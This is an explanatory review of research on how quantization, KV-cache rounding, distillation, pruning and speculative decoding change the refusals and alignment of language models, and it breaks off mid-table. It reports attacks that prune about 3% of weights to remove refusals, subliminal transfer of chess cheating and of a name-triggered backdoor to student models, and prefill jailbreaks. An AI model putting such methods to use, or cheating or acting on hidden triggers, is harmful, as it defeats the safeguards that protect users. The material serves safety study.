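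One 4-bit version of a model can refuse less often than the original, while another refuses more often. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 requests that it should refuse. The original fulfilled 14.7% of them, a plain 4-bit version 19.0% and a 4-bit AWQ version 11.0%. The plain version fulfilled only 13 more requests than the original and the AWQ version only 11 fewer, so chance could explain much of the difference.

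### Why the results conflict

Kaya ran the most informative experiment on this disagreement. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits is only one of many ways to change them by a given amount. If any change of that size made the model refuse less, the cause would be a general fragility in the model, but if only rounding did, the cause would be the particular pattern of rounding errors.

Kaya first looked for changes in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and found two. When Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let Qwen2.5-3B continue, the original model produced harmful content for 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit version for 24.2%, as scored by an automatic judge. The rise was about 19 points by Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error. Llama 3.2 3B changed in the opposite direction, complying with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4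 bits. But the 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harm.

Kaya then made altered copies of both models. Some had the real rounding errors shuffled among the weights, and others had random errors of the same overall size. The behaviour of these copies shifted in both directions but hardly changed on average. Reversing the sign of every real error shifted the estimate the opposite way, and doubling the errors roughly doubled the effect. So the pattern of errors determined the direction of each change.

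AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF leave different errors in the same model, so two teams can both test "the 4-bit version" correctly and get different results. This helps explain why studies conflict. In Kaya's tests, AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen but not the one in Llama, and the GGUF grade Q4_K_M reproduced neither. That fits Kadadekar's finding that Q4_K_M never changed refusals by more than 3 points. However, Kaya found no measurement that predicted which versions would change.

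A quality check would not have been enough either. Kaya made one copy of Llama with errors half the size of the real ones. It predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower.

Studies also disagree because they measure damage differently. Kaya found that even 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts, but the changes in each direction roughly cancelled out. A study that counts only lost refusals will therefore find some damage even if the overall refusal rate is the same.

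Refusal detectors can also be wrong. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) examined eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. The paper's first detector searched the opening of each reply for phrases such as a typical apology. In a sample that deliberately included known failures, it caught only a third of the refusals that human annotators had found. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the detector didn't recognise.

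With the corrected detector, refusals appeared to fall by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points after calibration against the human labels, partly because a reply that doesn't refuse isn't always helpful to a criminal. The human labels are imperfect too, since the two annotators often disagreed before settling on a final answer.

### Stereotypes, deception and other languages

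A model can keep refusing and still change in other ways. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) asked models to continue articles that open with a stereotype. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers, and Gemma-4-31B did so in 63.4%. When precision was reduced to as low as 4.0 bits per weight, these rates fell by at most about 1 percentage point and sometimes rose.

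At 2.8 bits and below, they fell by 25 to 54 points. The two most compressed versions of Qwen just repeated the opening in 26% and 53% of their answers. Gemma at 2.2 bits kept writing instead of repeating the opening, but it endorsed the stereotype more often, by 17 points according to one judge and 5 according to the other. Refusal behavior changed much less. Qwen at 2.8 bits refused harmful requests as reliably as the original, and Gemma's refusal rate fell by 5.7 points.

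Ferrara also measured how many bits per weight each file used. The two "3-bit" files used 4.0 and 4.3, because the format keeps some parts at higher precision. Grouping studies by the number in the file name could therefore combine models with quite different amounts of rounding.

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found damage in three smaller models stored at a nominal 3 bits. They tested the models for social bias with multiple-choice questions, many of which have "unknown" as the right answer. Of the questions a model had answered without bias before its precision was reduced, 6 to 21% drew a stereotyped answer at least some of the time afterward. Like a count of lost refusals, this figure leaves out any answers that improved. But the models also chose "unknown" 17.4% less often, which suggests a real overall shift.

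Deception is more central to alignment, but researchers have tested it less. Agnihotri and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B requests to deceive somebody, and the original model complied with 42.7% of them. Compliance was 47.0% at 8 bits, 45.3% with AWQ and 53.7% with plain 4-bit rounding. The 4-bit model could still follow clear instructions almost as well as before, so it hadn't just broken down. However, this tests whether a model will deceive on request, not whether it misleads its own user.

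A model that breaks down at lower precision can look as if it has lost its alignment. Storing the smaller Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits raised the share of harmful requests that a judge counted as fulfilled from 56.7% to 77.6%. But it also raised the share of its answers to those requests that were repetitive enough to count as incoherent, from 3% to 42%.

Safety training may also be more fragile outside English. Al Hakim and colleagues found that quantizing Qwen2.5 7B with GPTQ left its share of safe answers at 87% in English but lowered it from 81.3% to 74.5% in Korean and from 81.4% to 72.3% in Arabic. They counted nonsensical answers separately from safe ones, so part of the drop may reflect a poorer command of the language. Whatever the cause, a lab that tested its quantized model only in English would miss the drop.

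### Quantizing the KV cache

Engineers can also round the numbers in the KV cache, a practice that Xu and colleagues call a production default in serving software. Mistral-7B stopped refusing some requests when its cache was rounded, and their explanation starts with the same outlier problem as in the four-weight example.

Each stored key or value is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A few channels have much larger numbers than the rest. If a whole layer shares one rounding scale, these large numbers make the scale coarse, and the channels with small numbers lose most of their detail. In some models, the information behind refusals is in those channels, so the rounding destroys it.

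Xu and colleagues test for this by finding the layer where rounding costs the most refusals, then giving each channel in that layer its own scale. They calculate

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with one scale).

PCR stands for per-channel reduction. A value near 1 means that giving each channel its own scale restores nearly all the refusals. This can work so well because squared rounding error grows with the square of the range a scale must cover. If the channels that matter for refusals have a tenth of the range of the largest outlier, separate scales cut their squared error by 1 − 0.1², or 99%.

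In other models, the refusal information is in the outlier channels. These channels already have a suitable scale, so a finer scale helps little, and engineers have to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. Some models spread the information over many layers. Yi-1.5-9B has 48 layers, and rounding any one of 33 of them alone removed more than 10% of the model's refusals. The information is much more concentrated in Qwen-2.5-7B, where rounding the first layer to 3 bits reversed 68.8% of refusals. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou attribute these differences to the models' post-training, not their architecture.

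The number of bits is also an unreliable guide to how many refusals a model will lose. In simulated 8-bit rounding with evenly spaced values, the Qwen model lost 0.2% of its refusals. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, it lost 7.1% with one 8-bit format and 30.3% with another. Both formats space their values unevenly to cover a wider range, which leaves less detail for each number.

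These percentages count only changes from refusal to compliance, but the 0.2% result suggests that random switching adds little to them. How researchers detect refusals may matter more. Abbas and colleagues cite a case in which a keyword detector showed Qwen2.5-3B refusing less with a compressed cache, but a classifier did not. Xu and colleagues used a classifier that agreed well with human reviewers.

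### Do larger models hold up better?

Larger models seem to behave more consistently across quantization methods, as Kharinaev and colleagues (2025) found in work cited by Al Hakim and colleagues. The cache experiments show a similar pattern. Unlike Mistral-7B, the 24-billion-weight Mistral-Small had no serious loss of refusals with a 4-bit cache. Qwen's 72-billion-weight model also tolerated far more rounding than the 7-billion-weight version, though at 2 bits it lost 98.4% of its refusals.

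Nearly all of these experiments used small open models, so they don't show what happens in frontier labs' own systems. Kadadekar's largest models have about 7 billion weights, and Kaya's largest have 4 billion. Frontier models are much larger, which may help them keep their safety training. Labs can also choose formats and calibration data to suit their models, and compare a quantized model with the original before releasing it. But a large lab serves so many requests that even a small change in refusals would affect many people.

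### Repairs

In the lowest-overhead repair for the KV cache, engineers use the PCR test to decide whether to give each group of 64 channels its own scale, keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, or do both. Xu and colleagues report that the test takes about 35 minutes on one chip and that the repair recovers up to 97% of the lost refusals. The repair adds less than 1% to response times and typically 0 to 7% to the cache's memory.

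For weights, Chen and colleagues propose a short round of extra training, which they call Q-resafe. They give the same prompts to the original and the quantized model, then train the quantized model to prefer the original's answers. They update only the weights that matter most for safety, to preserve the model's other abilities. In Llama 2 7B quantized with a method called QLoRA, this cut the attack success rate from 42.3% to 2.4%, compared with 0.3% for the unquantized model. For AWQ, they kept the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and did no training. This lowered the rate under attack from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as the original's 25.1%.

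Wee and colleagues instead change what the quantization software minimises. Their objective is

loss = pull − 0.75 × push.

The pull term measures how far the quantized model's predictions are from those of the fine-tuned model. The push term measures how far they are from those of the model before fine-tuning, on the tokens where the two differ most. Minimising the whole loss draws the quantized model towards the safer, fine-tuned model and away from the earlier one. Compared with the best existing method, this recovered about half of the lost SafetyBench score on Llama 3.1 8B but only about a tenth on Qwen2 7B.

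Critical Weight Protection, from Al Hakim and colleagues, keeps the weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. The main experiments keep 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which averages 11.2 bits per weight and gives up most of the saving. The results are also better than undoing the damage would explain. In Korean, Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 15.2% of harmful prompts originally, 9.6% with AWQ, and 66.1% with Critical Weight Protection. The protected model may have become more cautious in general, and a test made up of harmful prompts can't show whether it also refuses harmless ones.

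Keeping 20% of the weights is more practical, at an average of 6.4 bits. On two English tests, Llama still complied with fewer harmful requests than the original did, though its SafetyBench accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

### Training at the precision used in service

Developers can also use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the rounding errors. The weights are then already rounded when safety testing begins.

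There is limited evidence on whether training a model while quantizing it protects alignment. Chen and colleagues tested LLM-QAT, a method of this kind, on Llama 2 7B with ten harmless training examples. The attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits and 15.1% at 8 bits. Rounding errors are much smaller at 8 bits, so the extra training probably caused most of the increase. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. When Chen and colleagues used ten harmful examples instead, the rate at 4 bits rose to 71.2%. Anyone who uses such a method therefore has to choose the training data as carefully as in any other fine-tuning.

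Ferrara tested a much more extreme case, Bonsai-27B. The company Prism ML made it by training Qwen3.6-27B to work at about one bit per weight. Bonsai-27B still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. But when Ferrara asked it to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, it endorsed the stereotype in 28.1% of its answers, compared with 7.7% for Qwen3.6-27B.

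## What does a smaller model inherit from the larger one it was made from?

A company can make a smaller model from a large one by training a new model to imitate it (distillation) or by removing some of its weights (pruning). Both methods can preserve most of the ability that developers test for. It is harder to predict whether the smaller model will still refuse harmful requests and resist attacks, and some distilled models also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on.

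### How distillation works

In the simplest version, the larger model (the teacher) answers a large set of prompts, and developers train the smaller one (the student) to produce the same text. For each token y that the teacher wrote, training tries to reduce

loss = −log q(y),

where q(y) is the probability the student gives to that token. This requires only the teacher's written answers, so a developer can do it with a competitor's model.

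A developer who can also see the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match all of them. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p is the teacher's distribution, q is the student's, and the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

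Suppose the reply to a borderline request can begin with only one of two tokens, "Sorry" or "Sure". The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 70%, and this time it writes "Sorry". The table compares three possible students, using natural logarithms.

| Student's probability of "Sorry" | KL divergence | Loss on the written answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.082 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.357 |
| 95% | 0.324 | 0.051 |

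The KL divergence is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The loss on the written answer, however, keeps falling as the student gives that answer more probability, even past the teacher's probability. If the training data had many of the teacher's answers to the same prompt, about 30% would begin with "Sure", and the average loss would be lowest when the student gave the other opening a probability of 70%. But if the data has only one answer to each prompt, it doesn't show how close the teacher's two probabilities were.

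Matching probabilities works directly only if both models split text into the same tokens. It also takes a lot of storage, because a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. Developers can save space by storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

Developers also have to choose whose text to train the student on. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and the developer compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's at every token. A student makes mistakes that its teacher wouldn't, and only on-policy training lets it practice continuing after them.

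### How pruning works

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero. The simplest rule removes the smallest ones. A popular method called Wanda also takes account of the inputs, as AWQ does in quantization, and gives each weight w a score,

score = |w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the inputs that the weight multiplies, measured on sample text. A weight of 0.9 with inputs of size 0.1 scores 0.09, while a weight of 0.2 with inputs of size 2 scores 0.4. Wanda would remove the larger weight and keep the smaller one.

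Scattered zeros save little time on ordinary chips, which still multiply by them. Structured pruning avoids this problem by removing whole neurons, channels or layers, which makes the model itself smaller. It tends to do more damage, because it removes useful weights along with useless ones. Developers usually repair the model with further training, often distillation with the original model as the teacher.

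As with the calibration data used in quantization, sample text without harmful requests can make the weights behind refusals look dispensable.

### Which models companies make this way

Google said in its Gemini 1.5 technical report (2024) that it had distilled Flash from the larger Pro model. In the Gemini 2.5 report (2025), it said it had used distillation for models of Flash size and below, and had stored only part of the teacher's distribution to save space.

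Meta used both pruning and distillation to make the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. It pruned them from Llama 3.1 8B and trained them to match probabilities from the 8B and 70B models. It then put each through instruction and preference training, so their refusals don't come from pruning and distillation alone.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released small versions of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It made them by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

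You can't tell from a model's low price how a company made it. OpenAI could have distilled GPT-5.6 Luna from Sol, trained it separately or done some of both, and Anthropic could have made Haiku in any of these ways too. The experiments below are evidence about cheaper models only to the extent that companies make them with the methods the experiments test.

### A distilled model that lost its robustness

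The largest loss is in one of DeepSeek's small models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Llama 3.1 8B itself, as part of testing 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. Scores are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 56.9 | 2.6 |
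| Unfamiliar writing styles | 79.4 | 10.0 |
| Jailbreak resistance | 55.4 | 43.9 |
| Safety alignment | 96.6 | 73.4 |
| Answering harmless requests | 90.3 | 89.2 |

The "adversarial robustness" test here consists of simple classification questions, such as whether a review is positive, with small wording changes meant to cause mistakes. It does not involve jailbreaks. The R1 version of Qwen2.5-14B also did very badly, scoring 7.9. A different distillation method, IDA, raised the score on the same Qwen model and lowered it moderately on Llama.

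Deniz and colleagues blame off-policy training. R1 and its students split text into different tokens, so DeepSeek could not easily use R1's probabilities to correct the students' own answers. The students learned only from existing text, which can make a model overconfident, as in the "Sorry" example. According to this explanation, a small change in the input can then produce a completely different answer.

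To support this, they compared the models' internal values on 50 altered prompts, using a measure that is 1 when two sets of values point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The R1 version of Llama averaged 0.09 against the original and the IDA version averaged 0.83, so DeepSeek's training changed the model far more. But the comparison doesn't measure how sure either model was, so it supports only part of the explanation.

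The collapse is also suspiciously large. These questions have only two or three possible answers, so guessing should score between about 33 and 50. A model that scores 2.6 is probably failing to give usable answers. Deniz and colleagues cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens, and a model trained to reason at length may often have reached that limit before answering. Another model distilled from R1, based on Qwen3-8B, scored 65.6 on the same test, so distillation from R1 does not always cause this collapse.

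The smaller falls in safety and jailbreak resistance matter more for alignment, but they may not show that distillation removed anything. DeepSeek lists the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B as the student's starting point, not the version Meta trained to chat and refuse harmful requests. The baseline's high safety score suggests that the student was compared with Meta's chat version. If so, the student may never have had the safety training it seems to have lost. Either way, training on R1's answers did not give the student the refusals that Meta's training gave the chat version.

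### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also inherit more than its developers intended. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) have since repeated its main experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

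The experiment starts with a teacher model whose system prompt tells it to love a particular animal, such as owls. Researchers ask it to continue sequences of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then train a student, which starts as the same model without the system prompt, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the trained student names owls far more often than before. The control is a second student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher generated code or chains of thought, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour.

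Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect on Qwen2.5-7B and found that it also works for preferences about politicians. A student whose teacher had been told to favour Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. With Qwen, a few animals became less popular after training. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the number sequences of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones.

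In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a good explanation of why the two models had to match. It found that an instruction to love owls shifts a model's internal activations in a consistent direction. The shift has an obvious effect on conversations about animals and tiny effects on everything else the model writes, including which digits it picks.

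A student that starts from the same model as the teacher can reproduce those side effects on the numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for owls. A different model represents owls differently, so the same shift would have different side effects on its numbers, and learning to copy the teacher's numbers doesn't make it prefer owls. Blank and colleagues tested this by removing the shift's direction from the teacher while it generated the numbers, which eliminated nearly all of the transferred preference. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of it.

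Students can inherit harmful traits in the same way as a harmless fondness for owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested this with chess games against an opponent so strong that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They altered a teacher so that it nearly always cheated, had it write 100,000 number sequences, and trained three students on them. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before training. Control students, trained on numbers from teachers that had not been altered to cheat, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

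Researchers also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when something triggers it. Students that learned from the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the women's names the teacher had trained on, and never on prompts with men's names or no names. A test without any women's names would have missed the backdoor.

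The training method made a large difference. The 23.5% result came from students trained on about 90,000 sequences to match the teacher's probabilities over its 32 likeliest tokens. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate peaked at 17.0%. Probabilities contain much more information about the teacher than text does, so training on them is an efficient way to pass on useful behaviour, and probably unwanted behaviour too.

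A student model can also gain an ability from training data unrelated to that ability. One teacher had learned to count letters, and when a student was trained on its answers to ordinary instructions, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, did not improve.

### How fragile is subliminal learning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead.

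*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was too strong. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest possible add-on did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of sequences many times passed on the preference much less well than adding new ones. The paper suggests that a student can memorise a small set of sequences, and that anything that makes memorising harder pushes it towards learning the teacher's preference instead. Commercial distillation uses a lot of data, so full fine-tuning is not a reliable protection.

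Nief and colleagues found a second limit that is harder to dismiss. The effect often fades if the system prompt changes between training and testing. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to its 8.9% rate before training. This makes the effect less dependable, but also easier for a safety test to miss.

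The need for teacher and student to share a starting model probably matters most for cheaper tiers. A student with fewer weights than its teacher can't start from the same ones, so a company that distils its flagship into a new small model should mostly avoid the problem. A pruned model may be an exception because it keeps many of the original's weights. The risk is also more plausible when a lab trains a new version of a model on text from an earlier version of the same size.

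The rule has exceptions. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models. They also discuss phantom transfer, a related effect in which a different model picks up a teacher's preference from the teacher's ordinary written answers, even after filtering. Follow-up work found that those answers still contained faint hints of the preference, which a careful reader could often spot. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much any of this matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

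### The weights behind refusals

A more direct worry with pruning is that engineers might cut out the part of a model that makes it refuse harmful requests. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for such a part in the chat versions of Llama 2. They scored how important each weight was for refusing harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then picked out the weights that ranked high only for refusal.

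These weights made up about 3% of the total. Setting them to zero raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 0 to over 90%, while its accuracy on six general tests changed little. Freezing them didn't protect the model from harmful fine-tuning, apparently because such training can bypass them by changing other weights.

*Mask2Shield* (2026) cites a later attack called NeuroStrike that removes even less, fewer than 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers. It succeeds 76.9% of the time on average across more than 20 open models.

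But these results come from searching for the weights whose removal would do the most harm. Someone who prunes a model to save money isn't looking for those weights, and may remove or keep them by accident. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary pruning in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*. They removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights from six small models, with no retraining, and gave each model 100 harmful prompts.

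They report how many refusals each model lost and how many answers changed in either direction. If both figures come from the same 100 prompts, subtracting the first from the second gives the number of refusals each model gained.

| Model | Lost and gained at 10% | Lost and gained at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 and 11 | 14 and 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 9 and 9 | 10 and 12 |
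| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 and 2 | 7 and 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 and 3 | 4 and 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 and 7 | 7 and 5 |

Li and colleagues' figures for pruning don't support their conclusion that compression systematically weakens safety. At 20% pruning, the six models lost 44 refusals in total and gained 40. Pruning made the models' answers less stable but not much more compliant overall, as Kaya found with 8-bit rounding. The counts are also rough, because the software treated any answer containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, even if it gave harmful instructions along with a warning.

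Individual losses can still matter, because refusing one prompt doesn't undo the harm of helping a user write a phishing email in response to another. But a company that prunes this lightly should expect scattered changes, and would need to compare the two models' answers prompt by prompt to find them.

Structured pruning may do more damage. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) studied a method that removes 30% of the channels in selected parts of a model, choosing them afresh for each batch of requests. With this method, one model refused 38% of a set of jailbreak prompts, only slightly more than the 32% it refused when channels were removed at random. A modified version kept the channels that are usually most active on harmful prompts whenever a request looked harmful. This raised the refusal rate to 57% for the same amount of computation.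 Engineers can therefore prevent at least some of the loss of refusals by including harmful prompts when they decide which channels to keep.

### Pruning a model to make it safer

The same technique can also remove harmful behaviour. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, gave each weight a score based on

importance when the answer is unsafe / importance when the answer is safe

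and removed the weights with the highest scores. They worked in small steps and recalculated the scores after each one, stopping once about 3% of the weights were gone. In Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 22.8% to 1.17%.

But the model now refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its helpfulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. The tradeoff was better in the larger Mistral-Small, where unsafe answers fell from 15.8% to 3.83% and refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3% to 24.3%. Removing 3% of Mistral-7B's weights in a single pass cut its helpfulness to 2.70 and still left 11.2% of answers unsafe.

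Wei and colleagues also removed about 3% of a model's weights but got the opposite result. The share of weights removed therefore doesn't reliably predict how pruning will affect a model's safety, and anyone assessing a pruned model needs to know how its developers chose which weights to remove.

Other researchers have tried to make refusals depend less on a few neurons. During fine-tuning, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually remove the neurons that matter most for safety while training the model to refuse without them. This spreads the behaviour through the rest of the model and reduced the success of some attacks by up to 90%. *Mask2Shield* similarly switches the neurons off during training. When an attacker then found and removed the newly trained models' own most important safety neurons, 1 to 44 of 313 harmful prompts succeeded, compared with 80 to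 279 in the original models. Both methods are meant to stop deliberate attacks, but a model trained this way might also be safer to prune to cut costs.

### Why good imitation can fail on unusual inputs

Distillation works best for behaviour that appears often in the training examples. A student model trained on thousands of clear answers to ordinary questions will usually learn to answer such questions clearly. Most refusals of unusual requests are not in the data, so the student has to generalise from the examples it does have.

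A student can copy its teacher's answers in the training data without learning the reasons behind them. Suppose a teacher refuses to explain how to make a poison because it recognises the danger, however someone phrases the request. One student could copy every refusal in the training data by recognising the danger too, and another by just reacting to words like "poison". Both would get the same training loss, but they would behave differently when somebody hid the request in a story or wrote it in code. Training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities helps with borderline cases, but only for the prompts in the data.

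Even large models that weren't distilled resist some kinds of jailbreak much better than others. Deniz and colleagues found that within a single jailbreak test, a model's score on its best category was on average 47 points higher than on its worst. So a smaller model that learns to copy its teacher's response to one kind of jailbreak won't necessarily resist other kinds.

A very small student may also be unable to learn everything its teacher does, even from perfect data. In the model families that Deniz and colleagues compared, overall safety and security scores rose quickly up to about 4 billion weights and slowly after that. Qwen3.5 gained 14 points between 0.8 and 4 billion weights but only 3 more by 27 billion.

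Developers can narrow the gap between student and teacher by adding jailbreak attempts and other unusual prompts to the distillation data, and by correcting the student's own answers to them. They can also follow distillation with separate safety training, as Meta did with its small Llama models. Either way, they have to rerun the safety tests on the student, because it can match its teacher on every training prompt and still answer a new one differently.

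## When does faster text generation leave the output unchanged?

Standard speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing the probability of any answer, as a short proof shows. Some engineers loosen the standard rule to gain more speed. In experiments on open models, this has weakened resistance to jailbreaks much more than it has hurt coding or maths. Even a method that is exact in theory depends on software that implements it correctly, and in 2025 faults in such software made several of Anthropic's models worse for weeks.

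### How speculative decoding works

Reading the weights takes up most of each pass, so a chip can check several tokens in little more time than it needs to generate one. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022) used this to run T5-XXL, an older Google model, two to three times faster.

First, a small draft model writes a few tokens, say five, one after another. The main model then processes all five in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each. The software goes through them from left to right. If p(x) is the main model's probability for a token x and q(x) is the draft model's, the software accepts the token with probability

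min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

When it rejects a token, it also throws away the ones after it, since the draft model wrote them to follow the rejected one. It then draws a replacement with probability

max(p(x) − q(x), 0) / Σ max(p(v) − q(v), 0),

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. If all five tokens pass, the main model's pass has already produced the probabilities for a sixth, so the software draws that one too. Each round therefore adds between one and six tokens.

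### Why the standard rule is exact

A token x can get into the text in two ways. The draft model can propose it and the software accept it, which happens with probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x) / q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Or the software can reject the draft model's token and draw x as the replacement. The overall chance of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p(v), q(v)). Because the main model's probabilities add up to 1, this equals Σ max(p(v) − q(v), 0), which is also the bottom half of the replacement formula. The two cancel, leaving max(p(x) − q(x), 0). The total is

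min(p(x), q(x)) + max(p(x) − q(x), 0) = p(x).

The same argument applies at every position, so the probability of each complete answer is also unchanged.

Suppose the main model would open its reply to a borderline request with "Sorry" 70% of the time and "Sure" 30% of the time, while the draft model's figures are 40% and 60%. The software accepts every "Sorry" from the draft model, because 0.7 / 0.4 is more than 1. It accepts "Sure" half the time, because 0.3 / 0.6 is 0.5. It replaces each rejected "Sure" with "Sorry", because "Sorry" is the only token more likely under the main model than under the draft model.

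| Draft model writes | Probability | Accepted | Rejected and replaced with "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The reply opens with "Sorry" with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, the same as without the draft model. Even if the draft model always wrote "Sure", the software would reject that word 70% of the time, so the probability of "Sorry" would still be 0.7.

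A bad draft model makes the system slower. If each drafted token has a 90% chance of acceptance, a round of five drafted tokens produces 4.7 tokens on average, compared with 2.9 at a 70% chance.

### A test with a harmful draft model

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether real software behaves as the proof predicts. At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so the software should keep a drafted token only if the main model would have picked it too.

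Kadadekar trained a 1-billion-weight Llama model to prefer harmful answers, which cut the share of harmful requests it refused on its own from 93% to 2%. Kadadekar then used it to draft text for an ordinary 3-billion-weight Llama. All 4,006 answers were identical, character for character, to those produced with the normal draft model.

With speculative decoding on, 9.3% of 2,859 answers from three pairs of models differed from what the main model wrote alone, and the safety score changed in 10 answers. Kadadekar attributes the differences to rounding. Rounding would also explain why the choice of draft model made no difference, since checking several tokens at once can change the order in which the main model adds numbers, regardless of which draft model proposed the tokens.

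The models were small, and for a single pair the experiment could reliably detect only shifts in safety of about 7 to 8 percentage points or more. But the proof already gives a strong reason to expect no shift, so the experiment was needed mainly to rule out a serious bug.

### What happens under a looser rule

If the software accepted every drafted token in the "Sorry" example, refusals would fall from 70% to the draft model's 40%. Nobody would deploy that, because the main model would contribute nothing. But engineers have published many rules that accept more drafted tokens than the rule that leaves the output unchanged, though not all of them.

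The simplest rule adds a constant, ε, to the acceptance probability, which becomes min(1, p(x) / q(x) + ε). With ε at 0.2, the software accepts "Sure" 70% of the time instead of 50%, and refusals fall to 58%. Another rule, typical acceptance, keeps any token whose probability under the main model is above a threshold, and lowers the threshold when the main model's probability is spread over many tokens. If the threshold is below 0.3 in the example, the software accepts both openings and refusals fall to 40%. Other rules accept a token if it is the main model's second most likely token and close in probability to the first, or if the two models' probability distributions are similar enough.

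These rules could also increase refusals if the draft model were the more cautious of the two, but in practice a small draft model is often easier to jailbreak.

In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of six lossy rules. They paired 8-billion-weight Qwen and Llama models with draft models of about 1 billion weights or fewer, and varied how lenient each rule was. They tested the models on 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 prompt injections, which are attacks that hide unwanted instructions in the text a model reads. They also used programming and maths problems for comparison.

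The table shows how much of the main model's advantage over the draft model the system kept. A score of 100 means the system did as well as the main model, and 0 means it did as badly as the draft model. The lossy figures are averages over the six rules and their settings.

| Test | Qwen, exact | Qwen, lossy | Llama, exact | Llama, lossy |
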